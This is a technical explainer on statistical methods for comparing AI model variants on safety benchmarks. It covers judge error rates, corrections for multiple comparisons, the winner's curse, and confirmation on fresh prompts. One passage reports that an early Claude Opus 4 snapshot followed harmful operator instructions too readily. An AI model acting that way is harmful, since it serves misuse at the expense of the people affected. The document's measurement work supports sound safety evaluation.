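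Averaged over the eight attacks, however, Llama 2 was the safest, Qwen3 second and Vicuna last under all three methods, even though Llama 2's average rate fell from 45% with phrase matching to 10% with the language-model judge. Large differences between models can still show up with a poor judge, but small ones may not.

To see why, let p be a model's true unsafe-response rate, h the share of its unsafe answers that the judge flags, and f the share of its safe answers that the judge wrongly flags. The expected score is

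observed rate = h × p + f × (1 − p)

The number of prompts does not appear in this formula, so adding prompts brings the score closer to the observed rate rather than to p. When p is low, false alarms can make up most of the score. With p = 1%, h = 90% and f = 2%, the observed rate is 2.9%, and about two thirds of the flagged answers are safe.

If two models have the same h and the same f, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by h − f. A judge that is better than chance then shrinks the gap but keeps the models in the right order. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that its judge, which agreed with people on 93% of 200 answers, narrowed the gap between two training methods in this way.

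The order can change when h and f differ between models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example of two systems that each have a true rate of 50%, and a judge that labels 80% of each system's answers correctly. The observed rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge flags 76% of the first system's unsafe answers and 16% of its safe ones, but 90% and 30% of the second's. The paper also cites a real case in which judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for harm, but rarely made this error with other models.

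Suppose variant A has a true rate of unsafe answers of 12% and variant B has 15%. The judge flags 90% of the unsafe answers from both, but wrongly flags 8% of A's safe answers and only 2% of B's, perhaps because A explains its refusals at length. The observed rates are then 17.8% for A and 15.2% for B. With four variants and 5,000 prompts each, the honestly significant difference would be about 1.9 points. The observed gap is 2.6 points, so B would appear significantly safer under Tukey's method even though A is safer. Testing more prompts would make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

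*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* tested 12 wordings of the judge's instructions and found that changing the wording affected some models more than others. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%. GLM-5 looked less safe than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one wording (7.9% against 5.8%) and safer under another (15.0% against 16.8%). Without human labels, we can't tell which wording was more accurate.

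### Correcting for the judge

If people label a sample of the answers, the developer can estimate h and f and solve the formula for the true rate:

p = (observed rate − f) / (h − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction based on these two quantities. In the example, it brings variant A's rate from 17.8% back to 12%. The correction can be large. Chang and colleagues' judge gave an average non-refusal rate of 52.8%, but an audit of its verdicts lowered the estimate to 27.8%.

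The correction has its own standard error, which depends on the number of human labels. If the developer estimates A's false-alarm rate of 8% from 200 safe answers, the estimate has a standard error of 1.9 points. That alone adds about 2.1 points of uncertainty to A's corrected rate, four times as much as the choice of 5,000 prompts adds. Reducing this added uncertainty to half a point would take about 3,400 labelled safe answers.

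The developer also needs separate labels for each variant. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one set of error rates for several models requires justification, and that in a near-tie even a modest remaining bias can make the wrong model look better. The labelled answers should come from the same kind of prompts as the benchmark, because a judge's accuracy can depend on the prompts. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compared safety judges with reference labels across harm categories. Disagreement rose in 45 of the 49 combinations of judge and category after the prompts were transformed.

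## Which variants and benchmarks must the correction count?

Besides the standard error, the range test requires k, the number of variants. k should count every variant the developer could have picked based on its score, including those later discarded, because a discarded variant would have won with a luckier score. Statisticians call the set of comparisons that a correction covers the correction's family.

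Suppose a developer scores 30 equally safe variants and publishes the best, the worst and one in between. A reader who sees three variants will use the critical value for three, 3.31, but the right value, for 30, is 5.30. The range of 30 equal variants averages 4.09 standard errors, so the reader's test gives a false positive about 87% of the time. In R, `ptukey(qtukey(0.95, 3, Inf), 30, Inf, lower.tail = FALSE)` returns this probability. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of variants, with gaps in percentage points for 500 prompts and a true rate of 10%.

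| Variants scored | Correct critical q | The same gap in points | False positives when the reader uses 3.31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.31 | 4.4 | 5% |
| 10 | 4.47 | 6.0 | 36% |
| 20 | 5.01 | 6.7 | 70% |
| 30 | 5.30 | 7.1 | 87% |
| 100 | 6.09 | 8.2 | over 99.9% |

The problem is smaller if the developer chose only the winner by its score and fixed the two reference models in advance. If all 28 candidates and both references are equally safe, the range of the three published scores exceeds 3.31 about 22% of the time. The 5.30 threshold is stricter than necessary here because the developer doesn't compare the candidates with each other. A Bonferroni correction for the 56 comparisons between a candidate and a reference requires a gap of 4.7 standard errors.

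The correction must count the scores the developer could choose from, not the number of distinct models. A variant run through the benchmark five times counts five times if the developer keeps the lowest rate, but only once if the developer averages the runs. A variant doesn't count if the developer would have rejected it whatever its safety score, for example because it failed a helpfulness requirement set in advance and measured on other prompts.

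A rough count is usually good enough. If the developer isn't sure whether 30 or 40 variants could have been picked as the safest, using 40 raises the critical value only from 5.30 to 5.50.

### Leaving out the runner-up

The test of the winner against the runner-up needs no correction for k, but it must include the true runner-up. In the example of variants A to H, a developer who published only A, G and H would make G look like the runner-up. A leads G by 5.0 points (p = 0.029), so A would appear to be the safest variant, although B is only 2.0 points behind A.

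Omitting the runner-up can cause errors even if the developer doesn't choose the published rivals for their high rates. Suppose the developer publishes the winner of 30 equally safe variants alongside one other picked at random. The winner will look significantly safer on the ordinary test about 26% of the time. With two randomly picked rivals, it will look significantly safer than both about 9% of the time.

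A developer who doesn't want to publish all 30 scores can still let readers check the claim by giving the runner-up's rate and the number of variants scored.

### Private testing on a public leaderboard

The best-documented case of unreported variants comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that rates models by people's votes on pairs of anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled these contests from January to March 2025 for *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta's total was 43 when they included the separate vision leaderboard. Providers could withdraw variants, and the leaderboard showed scores only for publicly released models.

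Llama 4's published leaderboard score came from a different variant than the one people could download. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, said Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked variant was customized to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The published error margins imply a p-value of about 0.27 for this difference. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, a difference with a p-value of about 0.03.

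LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the gap between the identical copies is within the expected noise. That is correct, but a provider that submits many variants and publishes the best selects for this noise. LMArena also says that its rules for testing unreleased models have been public since March 2024 and that any provider may submit variants, as far as capacity allows.

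The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. The simulation by Singh and colleagues is weak evidence because their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, but their text gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena objects that the simulated spread was an arbitrary choice. Its own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it expects the advantage to vanish as new votes arrive. However, a fixed safety benchmark doesn't receive new votes, so the advantage from a lucky score remains.

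Under the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model first tested anonymously has a preliminary score until it gets enough new votes after release. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a ban on withdrawing scores and a limit of, for example, three variants at a time. Arena still allows multiple private variants and sends their results only to the provider, so readers can't determine k. Even the people involved count the variants differently. Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked at the AI company Cohere, report four private Cohere variants from January to March 2025, but LMArena counts nine unreleased Cohere models since January, including vision models.

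### What system cards disclose

For safety benchmarks that developers run themselves, outsiders depend on system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes testing several snapshots with full safety training, several without safeguards, and the final release candidate. Different snapshots were strongest in different areas of dangerous capability. Anthropic included all their scores in its assessment, and many of the dangerous-capability results come from whichever snapshot scored highest.

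Picking the highest of several noisy scores is cautious because it tends to overstate how dangerous the model is, whereas picking the lowest of several unsafe-response rates would understate the danger.

In the card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic says it based its risk assessment on the release candidates and on trends across snapshots. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that results come from the final snapshots unless otherwise specified. Readers can learn from these descriptions which model the scores belong to, but not how many snapshots Anthropic considered releasing or what rule it used to choose among them.

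A score can also come from an unreleased snapshot. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* quotes Anthropic's account of an outside assessment that tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. The snapshot followed harmful instructions from its operator too readily, and Anthropic had no results from the same tests on the final model.

OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes safety checks that begin once the company has a candidate for release. If a developer chooses one candidate on grounds other than safety and it passes the first time, k is 1. If it fails and the developer tests new candidates until one passes, k is the total number of candidates tested.

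### Testing checkpoints until one passes

Suppose a developer wants an unsafe-response rate below 10% and tests each new checkpoint on a new set of prompts. The developer stops training at the first checkpoint whose measured rate is significantly below 10%. If every checkpoint's true rate is exactly 10%, each test has a 5% chance of a false pass. The chance of at least one false pass is 40% within ten checkpoints and 64% within 20. With no limit on the number of checkpoints, one will eventually pass.

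The correction must count every checkpoint the developer would have tested, not just those tested so far. A developer who stops at the fourth checkpoint because it passed would have gone on to a fifth if it had failed. If the developer corrects only for the checkpoints tested so far, testing the first at the 5% level, the second at 5%/2, the third at 5%/3 and so on, the chance of a false pass within ten checkpoints is about 14%, and it keeps rising as more are tested.

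The developer can set the maximum number of tests in advance and correct for that number, even if training stops early. With a maximum of ten, each test uses a level of 0.5%. If the developer can't set a maximum, test number j can use a level of 5%/(j(j + 1)). The levels are then 2.5%, 0.83%, 0.42% and so on, and they never add up to more than 5%, however many tests there are.

When checkpoints compete with each other, the developer should use the critical q for the planned maximum number of checkpoints. The test of the winner against the runner-up also needs a correction if the developer repeats it after each new checkpoint and stops at the first significant lead. This correction is for the number of times the developer applies the test, not the number of variants.

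*nostalgebraist's shortform* raised this concern about Claude 4. Anthropic had run the same evaluations on many snapshots, and nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer, suspected that it had implicitly kept going until a snapshot passed enough of them. If so, the released model might be a "lucky roll" that passed these tests but would often fail similar ones.

One co-author on Anthropic's assessment replied that the team continued until it was reasonably confident no remaining problem was severe enough to delay the launch. That is still a stopping rule, though it depended on more than a fixed set of scores. Another said the team had not iterated very hard against the assessment, and that it was not meant as proof of safety.

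### Tuning variants on the same prompts

So far, the prompts have not influenced how the developer made the variants. That changes if the developer looks at the scores, adjusts the training and tests again on the same prompts.

Suppose each adjustment leaves the true rate unchanged but moves the score on these prompts up or down at random, with standard deviation s. If the developer makes ten separate adjustments to the original variant and picks the one with the lowest score, the score falls by about 1.5s on average. If the developer makes the adjustments one after another and keeps each one that lowers the score, it falls by an average of 0.4s per round, or 4s after ten rounds. The developer has scored about the same number of variants in both cases, and the true rate has not improved in either.

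Setting k to the number of scored variants doesn't correct for using benchmark scores to decide which changes to keep. Ten keep-or-discard decisions can lead to any of 2^10, or 1,024, final variants, but the developer has scored only the few along one path. A developer who reads the failed prompts can also train the model to refuse exactly those requests. The unsafe-response rate on the benchmark could then fall to zero with little change on other prompts, and no value of k accounts for that.

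The remedy is to stop tuning, freeze a shortlist and score it on prompts not used in the tuning. Only the shortlisted variants then count towards k. If the developer narrows 30 variants to three and tests those three on new prompts, the correct critical value is 3.31. The new prompts can be used this way only once. As nostalgebraist points out, if the model fails the final test and the developer tries to fix it, the test has begun to influence the training.

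Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, developed a more elaborate version for automatic searches over prompts and other settings around a fixed model. After the search, they freeze the shortlist and repeatedly split a separate pool of test items in two. They use one part to weight the candidates by their scores and the other to measure performance, then average the results across the splits. In experiments on MMLU-Pro with eleven open-weight models, reporting the winner's own score could change the conclusion about whether tuning had helped.

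The method is less suitable for a developer who will release a single variant. In the main experiments, a candidate's weight is proportional to e raised to the power of its score, with scores between 0 and 1. A candidate that scores 0.1 higher gets only about 10% more weight, so the result is close to the average of the whole shortlist. The formal guarantees also don't cover the search that produced the shortlist.

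### Several benchmarks, several winners

If ten equally safe variants are tested on four independent benchmarks, there is about a 50% chance that each benchmark has a different winner. In that case, a developer who chooses the benchmark after seeing the results can call any of four variants the safest. With a separate range test at the 5% level on each benchmark, the chance of at least one false positive is 19%.

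The correction depends on the claim:

- **Safest overall.** The developer names one main benchmark, or a weighted average of several, before scoring. No correction for the number of benchmarks is necessary.
- **Safest on at least one benchmark.** The developer divides 5% by the number of benchmarks. With four benchmarks and eight variants, the critical q rises from 4.29 to about 4.90. The gap between A and H, with a q of 4.82, would no longer be significant.
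- **Safest on every benchmark.** The same variant must beat the runner-up on each one. The developer can run each test at the 5% level, because extra benchmarks only make the claim harder to establish. This assumes the benchmarks use separate prompts.

Chandrahas's software can compare models on each part of a benchmark separately, and it applies the correction to every comparison it runs, not only to those a user wants to report.

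### The case against counting widely

Adding variants to the family makes real differences harder to detect. Suppose two variants truly differ by five standard errors, or 6.7 percentage points on 500 prompts with rates near 10%. Tukey's method has an 88% chance of detecting the difference if the family has three variants, 42% if it has 30 and 22% if it has 100. With 30 variants, it would take about 2.6 times as many prompts to reduce the gap required for significance to what it is with three.

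Missing a real difference can also be dangerous. If a developer releases a new model whenever it isn't significantly less safe than the current one, a stricter threshold makes it easier to release a less safe model. The developer should use the confidence interval to check how much less safe the new model could plausibly be.

Choosing the family is also partly a matter of judgment. A developer could include every variant it has ever trained or only those from last week, and the same gap might be significant under one definition but not the other. The developer could therefore choose a wide family to hide an unwelcome difference, or a narrow one to support a difference it likes.

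The developer should declare the family of comparisons before seeing any scores, listing the candidates, benchmarks, maximum number of tests and rule for choosing the winner. People may still disagree with the choice, but the developer can't adjust it to suit the results. The claim also limits which families are reasonable, since "the safest of our 30 candidates" requires one that includes all 30.

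Sometimes widening the family of comparisons does not change the results. In Chandrahas's comparison of nine models, Holm's method would have given the same results for the eight gaps between neighbours whether the family included all 36 pairs or only those eight, because the clear differences pass first in either case.

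## How much of the winner's lead will survive a fresh test?

In the example of variants A to H, probably about half of A's lead will survive. A significance test can show that the variants differ, but it doesn't correct the winner's score. A's unsafe-response rate of 12.0% is the lowest of eight noisy numbers, and the lowest number is usually due partly to luck, an effect called the winner's curse. On new prompts of the same kind, A's rate will probably be higher.

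### How large the bias is

If all eight variants are equally safe, the gap between the highest and lowest measured rates averages 2.85 standard errors. By symmetry, half of that gap lies below the true rate, so the winner looks safer than it is by 1.42 standard errors on average, or 2.3 points in the example. That is more than A's 2.0-point lead over B. A developer who compares the winner with a model fixed in advance would count those 2.3 points as an improvement.

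Luck has usually helped the runner-up too, by an average of 0.85 standard errors, or 1.4 points. Comparing the top two therefore cancels part of the bias but still overstates the lead by 0.9 points.

The bias grows slowly with the number of variants, from 1.16 standard errors for five to 1.87 for twenty. Testing every variant on the same prompts reduces it. If the variants' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the bias for eight equally safe variants falls from 2.3 to 1.6 points.

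Ordinary confidence intervals are also unreliable for the winner. Its 95% interval lies entirely below its true rate whenever the lowest of the eight errors is below −1.96 standard errors. If each variant is tested on separate prompts, this happens in 1 − 0.975^8, or 18%, of evaluations.

Real differences between variants reduce the bias, because the winner then owes more of its position to being safe. Suppose the true rates follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ. The observed rates then have a standard deviation of √(τ² + SE²), where SE is the standard error of one rate, and the winner is on average 1.42 times that far below the mean. A share SE²/(τ² + SE²) of this distance is luck, so for eight variants

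bias = 1.42 × SE² / √(τ² + SE²)

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive the same formula for any number of candidates. With the example's standard error of 1.62 points, it gives these values:

| Standard deviation of the true rates (points) | Share of the winner's distance from the mean that is luck | Average bias (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.3 |
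| 1.6 | 50% | 1.6 |
| 3.2 | 20% | 1.0 |
| 8.1 | 4% | 0.5 |

The eight observed rates have a variance of 5.31 squared points, of which noise accounts for about 2.62. That leaves 2.70 for real differences, so τ is about 1.6 points and the expected bias is also about 1.6.

Decision analysts call the same effect the optimizer's curse. In the standard illustration, described in the entry *Optimizer's curse*, someone picks the highest of three noisy estimates of equally good options and overestimates its value by 0.85 standard errors. Smith and Winkler (2007) report in a correction to *The Optimizer's Curse* that the overestimate falls to 0.54 standard errors when the true values are one standard error apart, 0.21 when they are two apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. Their original paper gave 0.22 for a separation of one because of a simulation error, so the bias fades more slowly than that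 paper suggested.

### Estimating the bias by resampling

Xu and colleagues estimate the bias from the benchmark scores themselves, using an m-out-of-N bootstrap. For unsafe-response rates it works as follows:

1. Put the scores in a table with one row per prompt and one column per variant.
2. Draw m of the N rows at random with replacement, where m is N^0.9 rounded down. For 500 prompts, m is 268.
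3. Find the variant with the lowest rate in this resample, and subtract that rate from the same variant's rate on all N prompts. The difference is how lucky the resample's winner was.
4. Repeat thousands of times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(m/N), because a sample of m prompts is noisier than one of N.
6. Add the result to the winner's published rate.

```python
import numpy as np
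def winner_correction(X, runs=5000, seed=0):
    rng = np.random.default_rng(seed)
    N = len(X)
    m = int(N**0.9)
    full, total = X.mean(axis=0), 0
    for _ in range(runs):
        r = X[rng.integers(0, N, m)].mean(axis=0)
        w = r.argmin()
        total += full[w] - r[w]
    return np.sqrt(m / N) * total / runs
```

An ordinary bootstrap draws N rows. It treats the observed gaps between variants as real, although some are noise, and so underestimates the role of luck. Drawing fewer rows (a smaller m) makes the noise in each resample larger relative to those gaps. If m is too small, however, the noise also hides real differences and the correction becomes too large.

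The method assumes a fixed set of models and independent prompts from one population, but allows any correlation between models on the same prompt. The proof that it removes most of the bias also assumes that the models fall into groups with exactly equal true scores and clear gaps between groups. Xu and colleagues call this an idealization. They also tested the assumption of independent prompts by allowing results on related tasks to be correlated. The correction for SWE-bench Verified hardly changed, but the correction for a set of customer-service tasks rose from 0.18 to 1.05 points.

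Across 14 benchmarks of capability or answer quality, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 points on a test with 988 prompts to 3.86 points on one with 50. On SWE-bench Verified, the correction lowered the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than this correction.

The same resamples show how uncertain the ranking is. For each model, Xu and colleagues take the range of ranks that covers the middle 80% of resamples, then group neighbouring models whose ranges share a rank. This method puts 13 of the 173 models in the top group, or 29 if the ranges cover 99% of resamples.

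The correction was checked by choosing the leader on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring it on the other half. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, the leader's score was off by 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. Results varied by benchmark. On the 50-task instruction-following benchmark, the correction only reduced the overstatement from 7.8 points to 3.2, while on another 50-task benchmark it lowered the score by 1.6 points too much.

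A simulation modelled on SWE-bench Verified, in which the true scores were known, compared four corrections:

| Correction | Bias left in the winner's score (points) | Typical error of the corrected score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| m-out-of-N bootstrap | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Shrinkage | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Repeated sample splitting | 0.06 | 1.64 |

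The typical error is the root mean square error, which includes both random error and bias. Removing most of the bias reduced this error by only about a fifth, so a corrected score can still be quite inaccurate in any single evaluation.

The bootstrap can also overcorrect when there is almost no bias. For two models with true scores 10 points apart, the real bias is under 0.01 points, but the average correction was 0.18 points.

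### Shrinkage towards the mean

Shrinkage pulls every variant's rate towards the average of them all. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, give the usual formula:

corrected rate = α × observed rate + (1 − α) × average rate, with α = τ²/(τ² + SE²)

If the variants differ greatly, α is close to 1 and the estimated rates stay close to the observed ones. If the observed spread is no larger than noise would produce, α is zero and every variant's estimated rate is the average.

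In the example, α is 0.51 and the average rate is 15.5%, so A's rate rises from 12.0% to 13.7% and B's from 14.0% to 14.7%. This halves A's lead to 1.0 point. On 500 fresh prompts per variant, A would have about a 64% chance of scoring better than B again. The m-out-of-N bootstrap, with normal noise added to the eight rates, corrects A's rate by about 1.6 points, close to the 1.7-point rise here.

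If the model of the true rates is right, selection doesn't bias the shrunken rates, because they already account for how often an extreme score is luck. But eight variants are too few to estimate α well. Its 95% interval runs from 0 to about 0.88, so A's corrected rate could reasonably be anywhere from 12.4% to 15.5%.

The variants also need to be similar enough for their average to be informative. If one variant used a new and much better safety method and the other seven were ordinary checkpoints, shrinkage would lower that variant's score too much. Shrinkage probably did poorly in the SWE-bench simulation for a related reason. The 173 models differed so much overall that α was close to 1, so shrinkage lowered the leaders' scores by only 0.3 points, even though the leaders were close together.

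### Intervals for a selected winner

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2022), in *Inference on Winners*, point out that choosing the best performer biases the usual estimate and makes the usual confidence interval contain the true value too rarely. One remedy takes into account that A could have won only by scoring below B's 14.0%. If A's true rate is μ, the probability of a rate of 12.0% or lower, given that A won, is

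Φ((12.0 − μ)/SE) / Φ((14.0 − μ)/SE)

Setting this to 50% gives an estimate of 12.3%, and setting it to 97.5% and 2.5% gives a 95% interval of 8.8% to 17.3%. The ordinary interval is 8.8% to 15.2%.

The conditional interval is too wide to be useful when A and B give nearly the same number of unsafe answers. If B had given one more unsafe answer than A, the upper end would be about 60%. A win by one answer is compatible with a very wide range of true rates for A, since A might have been far worse than B and extremely lucky.

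Another approach widens all eight ordinary intervals until, 95% of the time, every one of them contains its variant's true value. A's interval is then reliable even if A was chosen for its score. When the variants are tested on separate prompts, each interval must extend 2.73 standard errors on either side, so A's runs from 7.6% to 16.4%. Andrews and colleagues' hybrid method combines the two approaches, using a simultaneous interval of this kind to limit the length of the conditional one.

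According to *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024), the hybrid's guarantee holds on average over all evaluations, but no longer for those that a particular variant wins. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) adds that the hybrid interval never quite matches the ordinary one, even when the winner is obvious, because the method reserves part of its 5% error for the simultaneous step.

Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, argue that a claim about one named treatment needs the stronger guarantee. They keep it by choosing the winner partly at random, so a better score raises a candidate's chance of selection but the top scorer doesn't always win. Because the analyst knows these chances exactly, the correction is easier and the intervals are much shorter. In their main illustration, the purely conditional intervals were about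 six times as long as these. A safety team might struggle to defend releasing the second-safest variant because of a random draw, even if that rarely happens.

### Which correction suits which purpose

| Method | Estimate of A's true rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.0% | 8.8% to 15.2% |
| m-out-of-N bootstrap | 13.6% | not calculated |
| Shrinkage | 13.7% | 11.3% to 16.1% |
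| Conditional on A winning | 12.3% | 8.8% to 17.3% |
| Simultaneous | 12.0% | 7.6% to 16.4% |

The shrinkage interval is too short because it treats α as known. The conditional estimate is lower than the shrunken one because it uses only A's and B's scores, not the whole group's average.

Berman and colleagues compared nine such methods on simulated experiments with two treatments and found none that was always best. They distinguish three aims: predicting how the chosen treatment will perform, predicting how the truly best treatment would perform, and choosing the best treatment. For the third aim, the developer should pick the variant with the best score on all the data. Corrections that only adjust the winner's score can't improve the choice, and using only half the data to choose makes a wrong choice more likely. For example, if two variants truly differ by 2 points, the worse one wins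 19% of the time with 500 prompts each and 27% with 250.

The best method for predicting the chosen treatment's performance depended on the true gap between treatments. When the treatments were equal or close, cross-fitting had the least bias. This method uses one half of the data to choose a treatment and the other half to score it, then swaps the halves and averages the two scores. When the gap was large, the uncorrected score did best. A developer doesn't know the true gap in advance. Cross-fitting may also select a different variant from each half, in which case the average doesn't describe either one.

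### Repeated selection

Hu and Tang studied systems that select repeatedly. In each round of their main experiments, a language model wrote four candidate revisions of its own instructions. The system scored them on a small set of questions and kept the best one if it scored higher than the current instructions. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 questions that the system never used. The tasks tested classification and mathematics, not safety.

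Most rewrites after the first made the model worse, which makes the winner's curse more severe. If a change is truly harmful by one standard error, the system keeps it only when luck makes it look helpful. On average, such changes look 1.53 standard errors better than they are when they are kept. The accepted changes can therefore appear to improve the model steadily while it gets worse.

In a pre-registered study with eight runs per setting, the final score on a reused set of 16 questions was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the 600 unused questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. In another experiment, a newer model started from instructions that were already good. With 16 questions, the reported gains averaged 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but real accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one and didn't change on the other.

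Stricter rules for accepting a change did not help. Under one rule, the system picked the candidate that scored best on eight of the 16 questions and kept it only if it also beat the current instructions on the other eight. Runs with this rule ended 1.6 points lower than runs that simply kept the best scorer, although that difference could be chance. Eight questions are too few for a precise check, and the check was not a fresh test because the system reused both halves in every round.

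A separate check at the end worked better. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, but a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points because 64 questions is a small sample.

### Confirming the winner on fresh prompts

The simplest remedy is to choose the winner on one set of prompts and then score it and its rivals on new ones. The winner's luck on the first set has no effect on the second, so its new score is unbiased however the true rates are distributed.

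The fresh test must use new prompts, because new answers to the old ones would still reflect the luck of having drawn prompts that suit the winner. The rivals must be retested on the new prompts too. If these happen to be harder, every variant's rate will rise, and comparing the winner's new rate with the rivals' old ones would make the winner look worse than it is.

Once the developer has named the candidate, the fresh test needs no correction for the number of rivals. In the procedure from Laska and Meisner's *Testing Whether an Identified Treatment Is Best* (1989), the developer tests the candidate against each rival with a one-sided test at the 5% level and calls the candidate the safest only if every test is significant. As in the first step of Hung and Fithian's argument, a false claim requires a significant result against a rival that is at least as safe, which happens at most 5% of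 the time.

This holds however the variants are correlated, even if the runner-up is nearly a copy of the winner, and the standard errors can differ from pair to pair. The test can be one-sided because the developer chose the candidate before seeing the fresh scores. If each variant is tested on separate prompts, the candidate must lead each rival by 1.645 × √2, or 2.33, standard errors of a single rate. The earlier test of the winner against the runner-up on the original prompts requires a lead of 2.77.

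One unlucky comparison is enough to spoil the claim, a weakness shared by drug trials that must succeed on several outcomes. According to an infographic from the US regulator, the FDA, requiring success on all of them makes a false claim less likely than relying on any single one, but may make it easier to miss a real benefit.

A developer who retests a shortlist can say only that the candidate is the safest variant on that shortlist. To claim that it is also safer than the discarded variants, the developer must also allow for the chance that the first stage wrongly discarded the safest one. Using a 2.5% error level at each stage keeps the total chance of error to at most 5%.

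### How many fresh prompts

To have an 80% chance of passing a one-sided test at the 5% level, a candidate's true lead must be 1.645 + 0.842, or 2.49, standard errors of the difference. With n prompts per variant, a variance of σ² for a single score and a correlation of ρ between two variants, that standard error is √(2σ²(1 − ρ)/n). Solving for n gives

n = 2σ²(1 − ρ) × (2.49/lead)²

For a true lead of 2 points and the example's variance of 0.1308, n is about 4,000 prompts per variant if each variant has its own prompts. If all the variants answer the same prompts and the correlation is 0.5, about 2,000 are enough.

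These numbers assume that only one rival is close. If all seven rivals are exactly 2 points behind, the candidate has to beat all seven, and its chance of doing so with 4,000 separate prompts per variant is only 45%. The table shows what each case requires for an 80% chance.

| True lead (points) | One close rival, separate prompts | One close rival, shared prompts (correlation 0.5) | Seven equally close rivals, separate prompts |
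|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 7,100 |
| 1 | 16,200 | 8,100 | 28,500 |

A developer should plan the fresh test around the lead that is likely to be real, which is smaller than the observed one. Variant A led by 2.0 points, but the best guess after shrinkage is 1.0, and detecting a lead half as large takes four times as many prompts. When failures are rarer, their variance is smaller, so detecting a lead of the same size takes fewer prompts. For true failure rates of 1% and 3%, roughly 600 separate prompts per variant would be enough.

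### Fresh prompts or all prompts at once

A developer with a fixed number of prompts could instead use all of them both to choose the winner and to test it against the runner-up. With a true lead of 2 points over one close rival, an 80% chance of success takes about 5,100 separate prompts per variant. If the developer splits those 5,100 instead, the best split is roughly 1,100 for choosing and 4,000 for confirming, which gives about a 72% chance. The one-sided test is more lenient, but not by enough to make up for the smaller sets.

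Using all the prompts in one test is therefore better if the developer only wants to know whether the winner is the safest, has not tuned the variants on those prompts, and can rely on the conditions for the simple test. The winner's published rate will still be too low, however. Confirming the winner on fresh prompts is worth the loss of statistical power if the developer also wants to publish an accurate rate, or if the variants have very unequal correlations.

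The choice is easier when the developer can write or buy more prompts. The developer can then use all the old prompts to choose a variant, which gives the best chance of picking the safest one, and use only the new prompts to test it. Pooling old and new prompts adds little bias to the published rate if most of them are new. With 500 old prompts and 4,000 new ones, even the 2.3-point bias for eight equal variants shrinks to about 0.3 points.
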